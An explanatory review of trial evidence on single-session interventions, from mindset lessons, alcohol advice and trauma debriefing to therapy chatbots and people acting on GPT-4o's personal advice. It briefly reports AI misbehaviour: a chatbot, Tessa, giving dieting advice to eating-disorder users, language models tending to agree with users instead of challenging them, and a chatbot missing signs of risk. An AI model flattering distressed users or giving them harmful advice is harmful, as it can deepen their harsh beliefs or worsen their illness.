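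The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. If lower-achieving students gain 0.11 and the other half gain nothing, the average for everyone is between 0.05 and 0.06, almost exactly what Macnamara and Burgoyne found. The two sides disagree about whether the benefit for struggling students is real. A subgroup result from an ordinary trial deserves the same suspicion as the best result among the megastudy's twelve programmes.

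This objection largely does not apply to the national study, because its authors had singled out lower achievers in advance. A separate team of statisticians, who did not know what the study was about, also found a benefit for these students. It is therefore reasonable to believe that this programme raised struggling students' grades by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but much less reasonable to expect the same of any growth mindset lesson. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* reports an estimate by Burnette's team that the effect of a future programme could lie anywhere between −0.08 and 0.35.

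### Short talks about drinking

Most people who receive a brief alcohol intervention have not asked for help, and neither have students who take a mindset lesson at school. They come to a doctor's surgery or an emergency department about something else, and staff ask a few routine questions about how much they drink. If they drink too much, a doctor or nurse tells them how their drinking compares with low-risk levels, explains the likely harms and advises them on how to cut down. Often the two also identify the situations in which the patient drinks most and write a plan. This usually takes a doctor 5 to 15 minutes and a nurse 20 to 30.

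*Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations* (Kaner, Beyer and colleagues, 2018) is a Cochrane systematic review of 69 trials. Its main analysis covers 34 of them, with 15,197 patients. A year later, patients in the control groups, who had received little or no advice, drank an average of 238 grams of alcohol a week. Patients who had received the intervention drank 20 grams less (confidence interval 12 to 28). The difference is about a pint of beer a week, or 8% of what the control groups drank.

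Not all of these were single sessions. The reviewers accepted up to five sessions if they took less than an hour in total. The extra sessions don't seem to account for the result, because counselling that went beyond those limits reduced drinking no more than the brief kind. However, only a few trials compared the two, and they left much uncertainty.

Another problem is that the patients reported their own drinking and usually knew what the trial was about. Someone whose doctor has told them to drink less may leave out a pint when a researcher rings a year later, and one unreported pint a week would account for the entire effect. But detailed questions about alcohol may make the control group drink less, and the comparison would then understate the talk's effect.

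The reviewers found that binge drinking fell only a little, from about 0.98 to 0.90 times a week, and they found no detectable change in how much people drank on drinking days. Only five of the 69 trials reported on harmful effects. In one of those, women binged more after the intervention.

The effect may also fade. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included*, an umbrella review of alcohol treatments, covers two reviews of trials in emergency departments. One found an effect of 0.15 in the first five months, 0.10 after six months and 0.06 after a year, when it was no longer significant. The other found that patients still drank 18 grams less alcohol a week after a year, close to the Cochrane figure.

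If the talk itself reduces drinking, a very short version might reduce it less. *Screening and brief alcohol intervention in routine primary care in the UK* (Kaner, Drummond and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial that compared a leaflet, five minutes of advice and 20 minutes of counselling. Drinking fell by similar amounts in all three groups. This could mean that a leaflet works as well as counselling, or that the patients would have cut down without either.

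In *Effectiveness of screening and ultra-brief intervention for hazardous drinking in primary care*, Kariyama and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 40 Japanese clinics either to give heavy drinkers a leaflet and less than a minute of advice from the doctor, or only to ask them three questions about alcohol. The 1,133 patients did not know what the trial was testing, partly because they were also asked about diet and smoking, so they had less reason than most trial participants to give the answers researchers wanted.

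After 24 weeks, patients at the clinics that gave a minute of advice had drunk 1,047 grams of alcohol in the previous four weeks, compared with 1,019 grams at the other clinics. The advice had no visible benefit, but the trial can't rule out a small one. The confidence interval runs from 150 grams less to 205 grams more, which includes the average effect in the Cochrane review, a reduction of 20 grams a week, or 80 grams over four weeks.

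### Brief contacts after a suicidal crisis

Hospitals also use short interventions for patients who have attempted suicide or are at risk of it. A common one is the safety plan, in which a staff member and the patient write down the warning signs of a crisis, what the patient can do to get through it, and whom to call.

*Brief suicide prevention interventions in acute care settings*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a 2020 analysis by the paediatrician Stephanie Doupnik and colleagues. The analysis combined 14 studies from hospitals, emergency departments and urgent care centres. Patients who received an intervention had lower odds of a later suicide attempt, with an odds ratio of 0.69. If 20 out of 100 patients would attempt suicide without an intervention, this ratio implies that about 15 would with one. Symptoms of depression did not improve significantly.

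Patients typically met the staff only once, but in two of the largest studies the contact continued by telephone. One study, in eight American emergency departments, offered up to seven calls over the following year. In the other, staff at hospitals for military veterans wrote a safety plan with each patient and then called at least twice. Because of the calls, neither study tested a single session or can show how much the first meeting achieved by itself. Both also compared different periods or different hospitals instead of randomly assigning patients.

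*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of only randomised trials, found an odds ratio of 0.72 across 23 trials with adults who had attempted suicide. Adjusting for possible unpublished trials moved the ratio to 0.84, which was no longer significant, though Homan and colleagues consider that adjustment unreliable when trials differ so much. Suicidal thoughts also decreased, with an effect size of 0.20 that weakened over time.

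Homan and colleagues conclude that these interventions can prevent further attempts "even when delivered in a single session". The trials they list give little support for this. The interventions based on psychotherapy averaged five sessions. One trial began with a single hour of education but followed it with nine more contacts. Two others tested one conversation of 30 to 60 minutes in hospital, without a series of calls afterwards. These two trials had at most 30 patients in each group, and the reviewers list neither as effective.

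The most encouraging evidence for a single contact comes from a French trial of telephone calls to patients who had left an emergency department. The reviewers list a call at one month as effective in reducing further suicide attempts, but not a call at three months. Each of these two groups had only 147 patients, so the difference may be due to chance.

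## Trauma debriefing, a single session that could do harm

Psychological debriefing is a session held soon after a traumatic event, in which people describe what happened and how they felt. It is meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive the event in flashbacks or nightmares, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. The 2025 umbrella review of single sessions left debriefing out. In two trials, people who were debriefed were worse off a year or more later than people who were not.

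### What happened in a session

In the Second World War, the US Army's chief historian, General Marshall, gathered soldiers after a battle to reconstruct it, and noted that talking seemed to raise their morale. In 1983 Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed a similar procedure for emergency workers. The psychologist Atle Dyregrov later published a close variant. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023) describes sessions in which a group of colleagues met for one to three hours, usually within three days of the event. A mental-health professional led each session with a specially trained member of the group's own profession.

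Dyregrov's version had seven stages. The leader first explained the rules, including that nobody had to say more than why they were there and what part they had played. Participants then described what had happened, what they had thought at the time, and what they had seen, heard and smelled. The next stage, usually the longest, covered emotions such as fear, guilt and helplessness. The leader then told participants that their reactions were normal and described symptoms that might follow, such as nightmares and irritability. The session ended with advice on coping, talking to family and friends, and finding more help.

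Bisson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, suggests that debriefing spread more because people wanted to help than because of any particular theory or evidence. The reasoning behind it was still plausible. Talking early was meant to help people make sense of the memory before they got used to avoiding it, and expecting nightmares was meant to make them less alarming.

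Debriefing spread to many settings. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists accounts of sessions for train drivers who had seen suicides, jurors in disturbing murder trials and medical students whose patients had died. Some British police forces made debriefing compulsory, as did banks in Britain and Australia. Employers also thought it might protect them from lawsuits.

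### The Cochrane review

Rose and colleagues conducted a Cochrane review of 15 trials of single-session debriefing, nine of which supplied usable data. They found no evidence that debriefing prevented PTSD or reduced distress.

The most quoted figure comes from a single trial at a Welsh burns unit, reported in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997). Thirteen months after the burn, the odds ratio for PTSD was 2.51 (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09).

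According to the review, 36 of the 77 patients in the debriefing group (47%) had PTSD, compared with 14 of the 56 in the control group (25%). Debriefed patients were therefore a little less than twice as likely to have it. The odds ratio is higher, at 2.51, because it compares odds, which are the number of people who have an outcome divided by the number who don't. The odds of PTSD were 36/41, or 0.88, in the debriefing group and 14/42, or 0.33, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.6, and the reviewers got 2.51 by a slightly different method.

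Even those shares are much higher than the researchers observed. In the interviews at 13 months, they found PTSD in 16 debriefed patients (26%) and four control patients (9%). Another 20 patients in the debriefing group and ten in the control group had dropped out. Adding the dropouts to the observed cases gives exactly the reviewers' totals of 36 and 14, so the reviewers evidently counted everyone who dropped out as having PTSD. Thirty of the 50 cases behind the odds ratio of 2.51 are therefore dropouts whose condition at 13 months was unknown. If some of the dropouts were well, this method makes debriefing look more harmful, because more people left the debriefing group.

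Bisson's thesis gives slightly different counts for the patients who completed the trial, 15 of 57 and five of 46. The odds ratio from these counts is larger, at 2.93, but its confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 8.80, so the difference is not quite statistically significant. In the other trials, debriefing made no detectable difference to the number of people with PTSD.

The reviewers also compared how severe people's trauma symptoms were. A positive number in this table means symptoms were worse in the debriefing group.

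| Time of measurement | Trials | People | Difference in severity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 5 | 393 | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| 1–4 months | 5 | 356 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6–13 months | 3 | 265 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 1 | 61 | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

The review's abstract omits the minus sign from the interval for one to four months, which makes an uncertain result look like clear evidence of harm. In the first row, the burn patients' scores date from before their session, so debriefing can't have caused that part of the difference.

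Only the difference at 6–13 months is significant, and it depends on the burn trial, where it was 0.55. In the other two trials it was 0.06 and 0.09. Depression was also worse in the debriefing groups at that point, by 0.33. That difference appeared in two trials, at 0.42 among burn patients and 0.55 among victims of violent crime, but not in a third.

Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. That recommendation holds even without proof of harm, because an employer needs some evidence of benefit before forcing people to relive a trauma.

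Another meta-analysis from the same year seems to show that debriefing held back natural recovery. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (van Emmerik, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2002) combined seven studies and measured how much PTSD symptoms improved in each group. The improvement was 0.47 among people who received nothing, 0.65 among people who had another kind of session, and only 0.13 after debriefing on Mitchell's model.

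But these are before-and-after changes, so they don't measure the effect of debriefing directly. The confidence intervals for debriefing (−0.29 to 0.55) and for no treatment (0.28 to 0.66) also overlap considerably. Van Emmerik and colleagues concluded only that the sessions did not improve on natural recovery.

### The most distressed patients

*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) has the longest follow-up. The trial began with 106 people in an Oxford hospital after road accidents. Patients in the debriefing group had a session of about an hour, mostly within two days of the accident. A research worker went over the accident with them in detail, encouraged them to express their emotions and told them about common reactions.

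Three years later, the researchers reached 61 of the 106 patients. On average, trauma symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. But among patients whose initial distress scores were in roughly the top quarter, those who were debriefed still had symptoms, while those who were not had recovered. This gap was already visible after four months. Debriefing made no difference for patients who had been less distressed.

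This comparison involves only about 17 people. The debriefed patients among them also had more serious injuries, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

The debriefing group as a whole also reported more pain and more money problems after three years, and 20% of them described major chronic health problems, compared with 3% of the control group. An hour's conversation seems unlikely to have caused all this. A simpler explanation is that the debriefed patients had worse injuries to their arms and legs, although the difference in pain remained after the researchers adjusted for injuries.

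*Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues, 2006) reports a Dutch trial that tested which part of debriefing might cause harm. The trial randomly assigned 236 survivors of assaults and accidents to one of three groups about two weeks after the event. The first group had an emotional debriefing, in which they reconstructed the trauma and their feelings in detail but learned nothing about symptoms. The second had an educational debriefing, which covered symptoms and coping but left out the emotional stage. The third had no debriefing.

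PTSD symptoms declined in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. On a scale from 0 to 68, the average score after six months was 10.2 in the emotional group, 9.3 in the educational group and 9.6 in the control group.

The researchers then looked at people who showed at least two signs of high arousal before the session, such as sleeping badly or startling easily. Six weeks later, those who had the emotional debriefing had more severe PTSD symptoms than similar people in the control group. The statistical evidence for this is fairly strong (P = 0.005), even after allowing for the three kinds of early symptom the researchers checked. But only 59 people in the whole trial had such high arousal, and the difference was no longer detectable after six months.

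### Whether debriefing caused the harm

In the burn trial, the two groups differed before the sessions. Burns covered an average of 6.3% of the body in the debriefing group and 4.2% in the control group. In the debriefing group, 54% had thought their life was in danger and 25% had been in an accident that also injured someone else, compared with 37% and 4% in the control group.

Chance can produce such differences in a small trial, but the recruitment method may also have contributed. The person who recruited the patients held the list showing which group came next. Bisson acknowledges that this may have put more of the distressed patients in the debriefing group. A recruiter who believed in debriefing could have done this unintentionally, for example by waiting a day before approaching someone.

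When Bisson adjusted only for patients' initial symptoms, the debriefing group still had significantly worse trauma symptoms at 13 months. When he also adjusted for the size of the burn, the effect of debriefing was no longer significant (P = 0.30). He concluded that the session had most likely done neither good nor harm. His view carries some weight because he ran the trial and co-wrote the Cochrane review. The odds ratio of 2.51 is therefore a weak basis for estimating how much harm one conversation can do, whether with a therapist or a chatbot.

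Patients in the trial who had longer debriefings had worse PTSD symptoms a year later, but they had also been more distressed beforehand, so the result doesn't establish a dose-response relation. The sessions lasted from 20 minutes to two hours, and Bisson thinks the shortest were short because those patients had little to discuss.

Defenders of debriefing have also objected that these trials did not test the method Mitchell designed. He intended it for groups of emergency workers, and later argued that it should be only one part of a wider support programme. The burn patients had their sessions alone or with a relative, for an average of 45 minutes. Burns nurses led some sessions, with no previous psychiatric training beyond their basic nursing course. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* reports similar complaints about the Oxford trial, and adds that the staff in these trials asked for too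 much detail about the event.

Mayou and colleagues acknowledge that their session was shorter and less structured than the original. The objection is a good reason not to assume that group debriefing is harmful, but it doesn't show that group debriefing works.

The trials closer to the original method found neither benefit nor harm. Rose and colleagues describe one with 1,050 American soldiers on a peacekeeping mission. Trained professionals debriefed some groups of soldiers, taught others about stress and left the rest alone, and the researchers found no differences between the groups over the next nine months. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* combined studies of people who had experienced trauma at work, including some without random assignment, and found no consistent benefit.

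Another defence is that symptoms naturally rise after a debriefing as people come to terms with the event. Bisson mentions this argument but knows of no evidence for it. If it were right, the debriefed patients should eventually have caught up with the others, but Rose and colleagues note that the gap between the groups widened over time in the two trials with the longest follow-up.

Patients' approval of debriefing does not show that it helped them. About half of the burn patients who answered a question about their debriefing called it "definitely useful", but they did no better than the others.

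The trials give good evidence that a single individual debriefing doesn't prevent PTSD. The evidence that it harms the average person is weak and, like the small fall in readiness to change after the ten-minute depression programmes, has explanations that involve no harm. Harm to very distressed people is more credible because the Oxford and Amsterdam trials both found it, but the two results are based on few people and differ on how long the harm lasts.

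### How one session might make people worse

One possible mechanism is renewed arousal. Recounting a trauma in detail can bring back the fear, and a short session may end before the fear subsides, whereas single-session treatment for phobias allows time for it to ease. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that strong arousal may also interfere with how the brain stores the memory and leave people feeling less in control.

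The Amsterdam trial is the best evidence for this explanation, because only the emotional debriefing had a bad effect, and only on people who were already highly aroused. The Oxford result fits too, although its session combined emotional and educational elements. Neither trial measured arousal during the session, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

The evidence is mostly against another possible cause of harm, that hearing a list of symptoms during debriefing leads people to expect illness. They might start to notice the symptoms or see ordinary distress as a disorder. In the Amsterdam trial, people who learned about symptoms without discussing their emotions did no worse than the control group. In the trial with victims of violent crime, 12 of 52 people who received only education had PTSD, according to the review, compared with 17 of 51 who received nothing. Both trials could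 have missed a small effect, but neither suggests that the information itself was harmful.

A third possibility is that a formal session displaces support from friends and family. A woman who has spent an hour describing a crash to a professional may not want to go over it again at home, and her husband may assume she has already had the help she needs.

There is little evidence that debriefing displaces support from family and friends. In *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, 64 students watched a distressing video of paramedics at a road accident. Half then had a debriefing, while the others had tea and biscuits and talked among themselves. A month later the two groups' distress did not differ, but the debriefed students were more likely to recall having wanted to talk to someone about the video. Perhaps the formal session replaced a conversation they would have preferred,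 or it made them want to talk more. In the Oxford trial, the debriefed patients also received a leaflet encouraging them to seek support from family and friends, so if the session displaced that support, it did so despite the advice.

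## Single chatbot sessions for personal distress

Trauma debriefing asked people to go back over a painful event in detail. Overit, a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup, also starts with what happened, but most of its questions are about what the person has concluded from it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) compared one conversation of about 20 minutes with no conversation. The 254 participants were adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup and take part in studies for pay.

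### Four phases of one conversation

Before the conversation, the user fills in a questionnaire about their distress. The app passes the answers to the chatbot, along with the date of the breakup and the former partner's first name.

Suppose a woman's partner has left her after three years. In the first phase, the chatbot asks open questions about what happened and how she feels, and it has instructions to look for sweeping conclusions about herself. In the second phase, it must identify at least one of these, perhaps "He left because I am not enough", and ask what evidence there is for and against it. In the third phase, it asks "what if" questions, such as "What if he would have left anyone who wanted to settle down?" It must help her form at least one other interpretation of events without dismissing her pain. In the last phase, she says what now looks different, and the chatbot ends the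 conversation.

This is cognitive reappraisal, the method used in the most successful programme in the depression megastudy. Menzel and colleagues also drew on memory reconsolidation, the theory that recalling a painful memory makes it changeable for a few hours, so that a contradictory experience can alter it. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their trial whether this theory or ordinary reappraisal explains the results.

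### Why the designers worked against agreement

The training that makes language models seem empathic also inclines them to agree with the user. A chatbot that only sympathized with the woman might leave her more convinced that she is not enough. According to Menzel and colleagues, a model told both to comfort users and to challenge them tends to comfort them instead of challenging them. Models also follow instructions less reliably when given more of them.

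The app therefore splits the task between two calls to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each time the user writes something. One call writes the reply and receives only the instructions for the current phase. The other checks the last three exchanges for five milestones: a core belief, a challenge to it, serious consideration of another interpretation, a new insight and a natural ending. The conversation moves to the next phase mostly based on the number of turns, up to a limit of 18, but it can't leave the second phase until the check has found a core belief.

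Some participants found this directness uncomfortable and others valued it. Nobody in the trial talked to a version that only sympathised, so the results can't show whether being challenged made a difference.

### Distress after a week and a month

Scores on the distress questionnaire run from 16 to 64, and both groups started at about 36. Among people who answered again a week later, chatbot users had improved by 9.2 points and the control group by 3.7. Menzel and colleagues divided the difference by the spread of people's changes and reported an effect size of −0.70, where the minus sign means less distress. Dividing by the spread of the initial scores instead gives about −0.51, which is still a moderate effect.

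After about a month, chatbot users' scores were 9.8 points below their starting level and the control group's were 7.3 points below, an effect size of −0.26. The chatbot group's advantage in points was a little under half of what it had been at one week, because the control group had partly caught up while the chatbot users had not relapsed. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

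The main weakness is the assessment-only control. People in that group only filled in questionnaires and rated the app, so the chatbot's advantage includes the effects of attention, of putting the breakup into words and of expecting an AI app to help. Chatbot users, unlike the control group, also saw their distress as a "breakup recovery score" out of 100, and those who remembered a poor score may have wanted to report a better one. Their answers did not get worse at one month, when the survey showed no score, so the display probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

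A third of the participants had dropped out by day seven, in similar proportions from both groups. This could still bias the result if people left for different reasons, such as disappointment with the chatbot in one group and boredom in the other. If the 42 missing chatbot users and the missing controls improved only as much as the average control participant, the chatbot's advantage would shrink from 5.6 points to 3.6, an effect size of about 0.33.

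The one-month result is less certain. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and they invited only people who had finished everything on the first day. That excluded 27 of the 121 people assigned to the chatbot, and those 27 may have been the people it suited least.

Menzel and colleagues also built the chatbot they tested, but they preregistered the one-week comparison, which limits how much their hopes could have influenced that result. They acknowledge that small trials with inactive controls tend to exaggerate effects. However, they misread the umbrella review's 83% as a share of trials.

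The breakups were almost 18 months old on average, and nearly a third of the participants were already in a new relationship. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the first few weeks after a breakup, when people are often most upset.

### Amanda and the writing task

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) gave their comparison group a useful task in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. Amanda is OpenAI's general model GPT-4o with a paragraph of instructions to act as a relationship therapist. The instructions include reflecting what the client says, offering validation and empathy, and holding back advice for at least ten exchanges, but they do not include challenging beliefs.

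The 258 participants, most of them British, were in a relationship and had a specific problem they wanted to address. Half discussed it with Amanda. The others did a writing task of similar length that had helped couples in earlier research. This second group described a recent disagreement using only facts, then wrote how a neutral outsider who wished both partners well would see it. Finally, they considered what would make it hard to take that view in the next argument and how they might still do so.

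Over the following two weeks, 13 of 14 measures improved in both groups, including relationship satisfaction, communication and general well-being. The researchers had predicted that Amanda would do better than the writing task, but on almost every measure it did not.

The one exception was that, straight after the conversation, chatbot users reported less of a pattern in which their partner presses for a discussion and they withdraw. The difference was no longer significant two weeks later. With 14 measures, a single difference could easily be due to chance.

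Participants liked Amanda and rated its empathy 4.3 out of 5, though they found it somewhat repetitive. As with the burn patients who praised their debriefing, their approval was weak evidence that the session had helped more than the alternative.

### How the control changes the answer

In a study by Vowels and colleagues, users of the chatbot Amanda reported less distress about their relationship problem after the conversation, falling from 3.92 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale. Measured without a comparison group, that is an effect of 0.44. Distress fell almost as much in the writing group, from 3.50 to 2.82, and the difference between the two improvements is an effect of only 0.02.

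Part of overit's advantage might disappear in the same way. In Schleider and Weisz's trials with young people, the effect of single sessions was about a third as large against active controls as against no treatment or a waiting list. If the same ratio held for overit, its effect of 0.51 would fall to about 0.17 against a task such as writing about the breakup. This is only a rough guess, because nobody has run that comparison.

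The two trials differ in more than their control groups. Overit challenges beliefs, while Amanda mostly validates. Distress about an old breakup may also be easier to shift than a problem with a partner one still lives with, and Amanda's users were already fairly happy with their relationships, which left less room for improvement. Menzel and colleagues propose comparing overit with a chatbot that offers only support, which would show whether challenging beliefs helps.

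The Amanda trial also doesn't prove that the chatbot had no effect. No group only filled in questionnaires, so any improvement seen in both groups could have come from quarrels easing naturally or from a benefit that both tasks share. With only about 130 people per group, the trial could also have missed a small advantage for either task.

The right control depends on the question. A health service choosing between a chatbot and a cheap writing exercise needs the comparison with writing. The comparison with no conversation is more relevant for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening brooding, and for estimating the total harm a bad conversation could do. But the effect measured against no conversation also includes answers people give to please the researchers, which don't reflect a change in the person.

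### A scripted chatbot for people awaiting treatment

ED ESSI, the Eating Disorder Electronic Single-Session Intervention, is a chatbot that leads people through a 30-minute session of written conversation, short videos and exercises. Its designers wrote all its replies beforehand, and it does not use a language model. Health professionals and people who had recovered from eating disorders helped design it, and they considered a script the safest choice. In 2023 another eating-disorder chatbot, Tessa, had departed from its script and given dieting advice after it was modified for wider public use.

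Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested the ED ESSI chatbot with 60 people waiting for treatment at Australian clinics. Half used it, and the other half received information sheets on the same main topics, such as the effects of starvation and the value of regular eating. The sheets also took about 30 minutes to read.

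Both groups began at 4.0 on a symptom scale from 0 to 6. After a month the chatbot group averaged 3.5 and the control group 3.9, and after three months the averages were 3.1 and 3.7. The difference in how the groups' scores changed over the three months is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.003).

By the third month, though, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment with a psychologist, compared with 21 of the 30 controls. Based on the average number of appointments, the chatbot group had received about 137 sessions in total and the control group about 90. The chatbot may have encouraged people to take up treatment, which would be valuable, but the treatment itself could account for part of the later difference in symptoms. It is less likely to explain the one-month result, because a similar share of each group, about half, had started by then.

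The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the researchers did not conceal the assignments from the staff who enrolled people, a problem that also affected the trial of debriefing for burn patients. Nobody tested whether the control group had read the sheets.

The abstract is also more favourable than the results. It reports that depression fell significantly more with the chatbot than without it (P = 0.002), but that P value is for the change within the chatbot group. The comparison between the groups was not significant (P = 0.251). Most of the abstract's effect sizes also measure changes within the chatbot group, which include natural recovery.

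### Stress at work and at university

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) asked 100 employees of a large American technology company to discuss a stressful situation at work with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked them eleven questions, from what was troubling them to how they might see it as a challenge instead of a threat, and left them to find their own answers. The conversations took 23 minutes on average.

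Participants' self-rated stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group or follow-up measurement, so the fall may be due to the questions, a few minutes' pause or participants' wish to be polite. The results exclude people who quit partway through.

The researchers also used software to score the emotional tone of the messages, which became more positive towards the end. This adds little evidence, because the chatbot asked about troubling thoughts first and opportunities last. One participant complained of too much validation and wrote, "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

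A newer trial with the same first author did have an active control. Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, randomly assigned 237 computer science students to one of two AI tools. The first, GUIDE, asks five questions about a stressful situation, then creates an activity that might combine writing, a recorded voice and a timer. For example, a student dreading a conversation might rehearse it aloud and choose one small next step. The second tool helps students name the error in a negative thought and suggests ways to rephrase the thought.

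Stress fell by 0.65 points with GUIDE and 0.35 with the rephrasing tool, a reported effect size of 0.39. This is good evidence that the content or format of a single session can matter, even when both groups use AI. However, the tools differ in so many ways that the trial can't show which feature helped, and it measured stress with only one question, immediately afterwards. GUIDE is also mostly a tailored exercise, not a free conversation.

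The table puts these results on a common scale by dividing each group's average improvement by the spread of scores before the session. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Chatbot or tool | Time of measurement | Improvement with it | Improvement in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overit | One week | 0.85 | 0.34 (questionnaires only) | 0.51 |
| Overit | About one month | 0.90 | 0.67 (questionnaires only) | 0.24 |
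| Amanda, distress about the problem | Two weeks | 0.44 | 0.42 (writing task) | 0.02 |
| ED ESSI, eating-disorder symptoms | One month | 0.43 | 0.09 (information sheets) | 0.35 |
| Workplace chatbot | Immediately | 0.31 | No control group | Unknown |
| GUIDE | Immediately | 0.76 | 0.41 (rephrasing tool) | 0.35 |

The workplace chatbot's 0.31 looks respectable until one compares it with the 0.41 for the tool that lost to GUIDE.

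### Beliefs about oneself

Overit is supposed to reduce distress by changing what people believe about themselves, but the trial did not measure those beliefs directly. Instead, participants reported whether they had had a sudden insight. Straight after the session, 62% of chatbot users said they had, compared with 19% of people who had only filled in surveys. One user reported realising that they "had been carrying the blame" for the relationship's failure.

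People who reported an insight improved more over the following week, and insight statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. The insight may not have caused the improvement, since people who were already prepared to move on may have been more likely to have one.

The ED ESSI trial did measure a belief about oneself, confidence in one's ability to change. Chatbot users' confidence rose from 4.9 to 6.5 out of 10 immediately after the session but fell to 5.3 a month later. Roughly a quarter of the immediate effect remained, a steeper decline than the megastudy found for agency. The control group stayed at about 5 throughout.

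Broader views of oneself seem harder to change. *Future You* (2024) tested a conversation with an AI-generated version of the participant's older self. Straight afterwards, people felt less anxious and more connected to their future selves, but their self-esteem, optimism and sense of agency did not change significantly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), personalising a chatbot over five sessions made no difference to people's general belief in their own abilities, compared with an ordinary chatbot.

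Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, report a more lasting change. In their experiment with 400 people, a chatbot explained intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, and then helped participants apply it to situations from their own lives. Their humility scores rose and showed no detectable decline after two weeks. However, the chatbot taught the same quality that the questionnaire measured, so participants may partly have learned how a humble person would answer.

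### Signs of danger

Overit does not appear to make a large share of its users worse. A week after the conversation, 85% of the users who answered had lower distress scores than before, compared with 68% of the control group. But its designers took care to stop it from confirming people's harshest beliefs about themselves, and none of these trials tested a chatbot that did confirm them.

Some of the trials also kept out the people most at risk. The ED ESSI trial excluded anyone whose doctor had recorded a high medical or psychiatric risk, and the Amanda trial excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts or experience of domestic violence. These results therefore can't rule out the kind of harm that debriefing may have done to very distressed patients.

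Even after this screening, the researchers who read Amanda's conversations found three in which a therapist should have asked about the user's safety. Amanda responded adequately to one user, a woman who said she cried a lot, by discussing ways to cope and suggesting therapy. It did not follow up when another user described severe anxiety and low self-esteem, or when a third felt "like just giving up". Because of the screening, none of the three was thought to be in danger, but Amanda did not have this information.

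## Personal advice and agreement from a general chatbot

People who want advice about a job or a quarrel often ask ChatGPT or another general chatbot instead of one built for therapy. General chatbots aren't instructed to look for harsh beliefs and question them, and they may simply agree with the user. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured how many people say they acted on a general chatbot's advice after one conversation. A team from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities measured how people judge a quarrel after a chatbot takes their side.

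### The AI Security Institute's trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 adults, recruited in July 2025, who broadly matched the British population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. A computer then assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used language models.

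In eight versions, the chatbot discussed the chosen topic. These versions differed in whether the chatbot had instructions based on good practice in therapy, whether it had to suggest specific steps, and whether it could see the participant's answers and personal details. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked to the chatbot about their hobbies.

About 95% of the participants answered again two to three weeks later, far more than in most trials of single sessions. Among those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies said they had followed its advice. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. Luettgau and colleagues call it a 27% increase, which is relative to the 59.5%.

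### Why the 75% needs a comparison

The abstract leads with the 75% of people who reported following the chatbot's personal advice, but nearly 60% of the hobby group also reported following its advice. Some of them did act on it, such as by trying a new recipe, and others may have counted something they would have done anyway. Because the hobby group is an active control, only the 16-point difference between the groups can reflect anything particular to personal advice.

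Even the 16 points are not the share of people whose behaviour the conversation changed. A man who already intends to see a doctor about his knee, and goes after the chatbot recommends it, has followed the advice without changing what he does. To measure the change, researchers would need another group with similar problems and no conversation, and they would have to ask everyone whether they had seen a doctor. The true effect on behaviour could be smaller than 16 points. It could also be larger, because the hobby conversations probably changed some people's behaviour too.

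Nobody checked what participants had actually done. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. By topic, 73% of people followed advice on health, 65% on careers and 71% on relationships. All three are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the two analyses presumably count different people.

### High stakes and personal details

People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and the rate stayed above 60% even for the riskiest suggestions. A language model rated the stakes of the most important piece of advice in each conversation by how much it could affect the person, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take.

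People may still be modestly less likely to follow advice when the stakes are higher, because the estimate pointed slightly in that direction and its interval only just included zero. People with the most serious problems were also the least likely to follow the advice, though 62% of them said they had. Researchers did not assign participants to receive drastic advice, and someone who asks a chatbot how to resign has probably half decided to do so. This would make high-stakes advice look more influential than it is.

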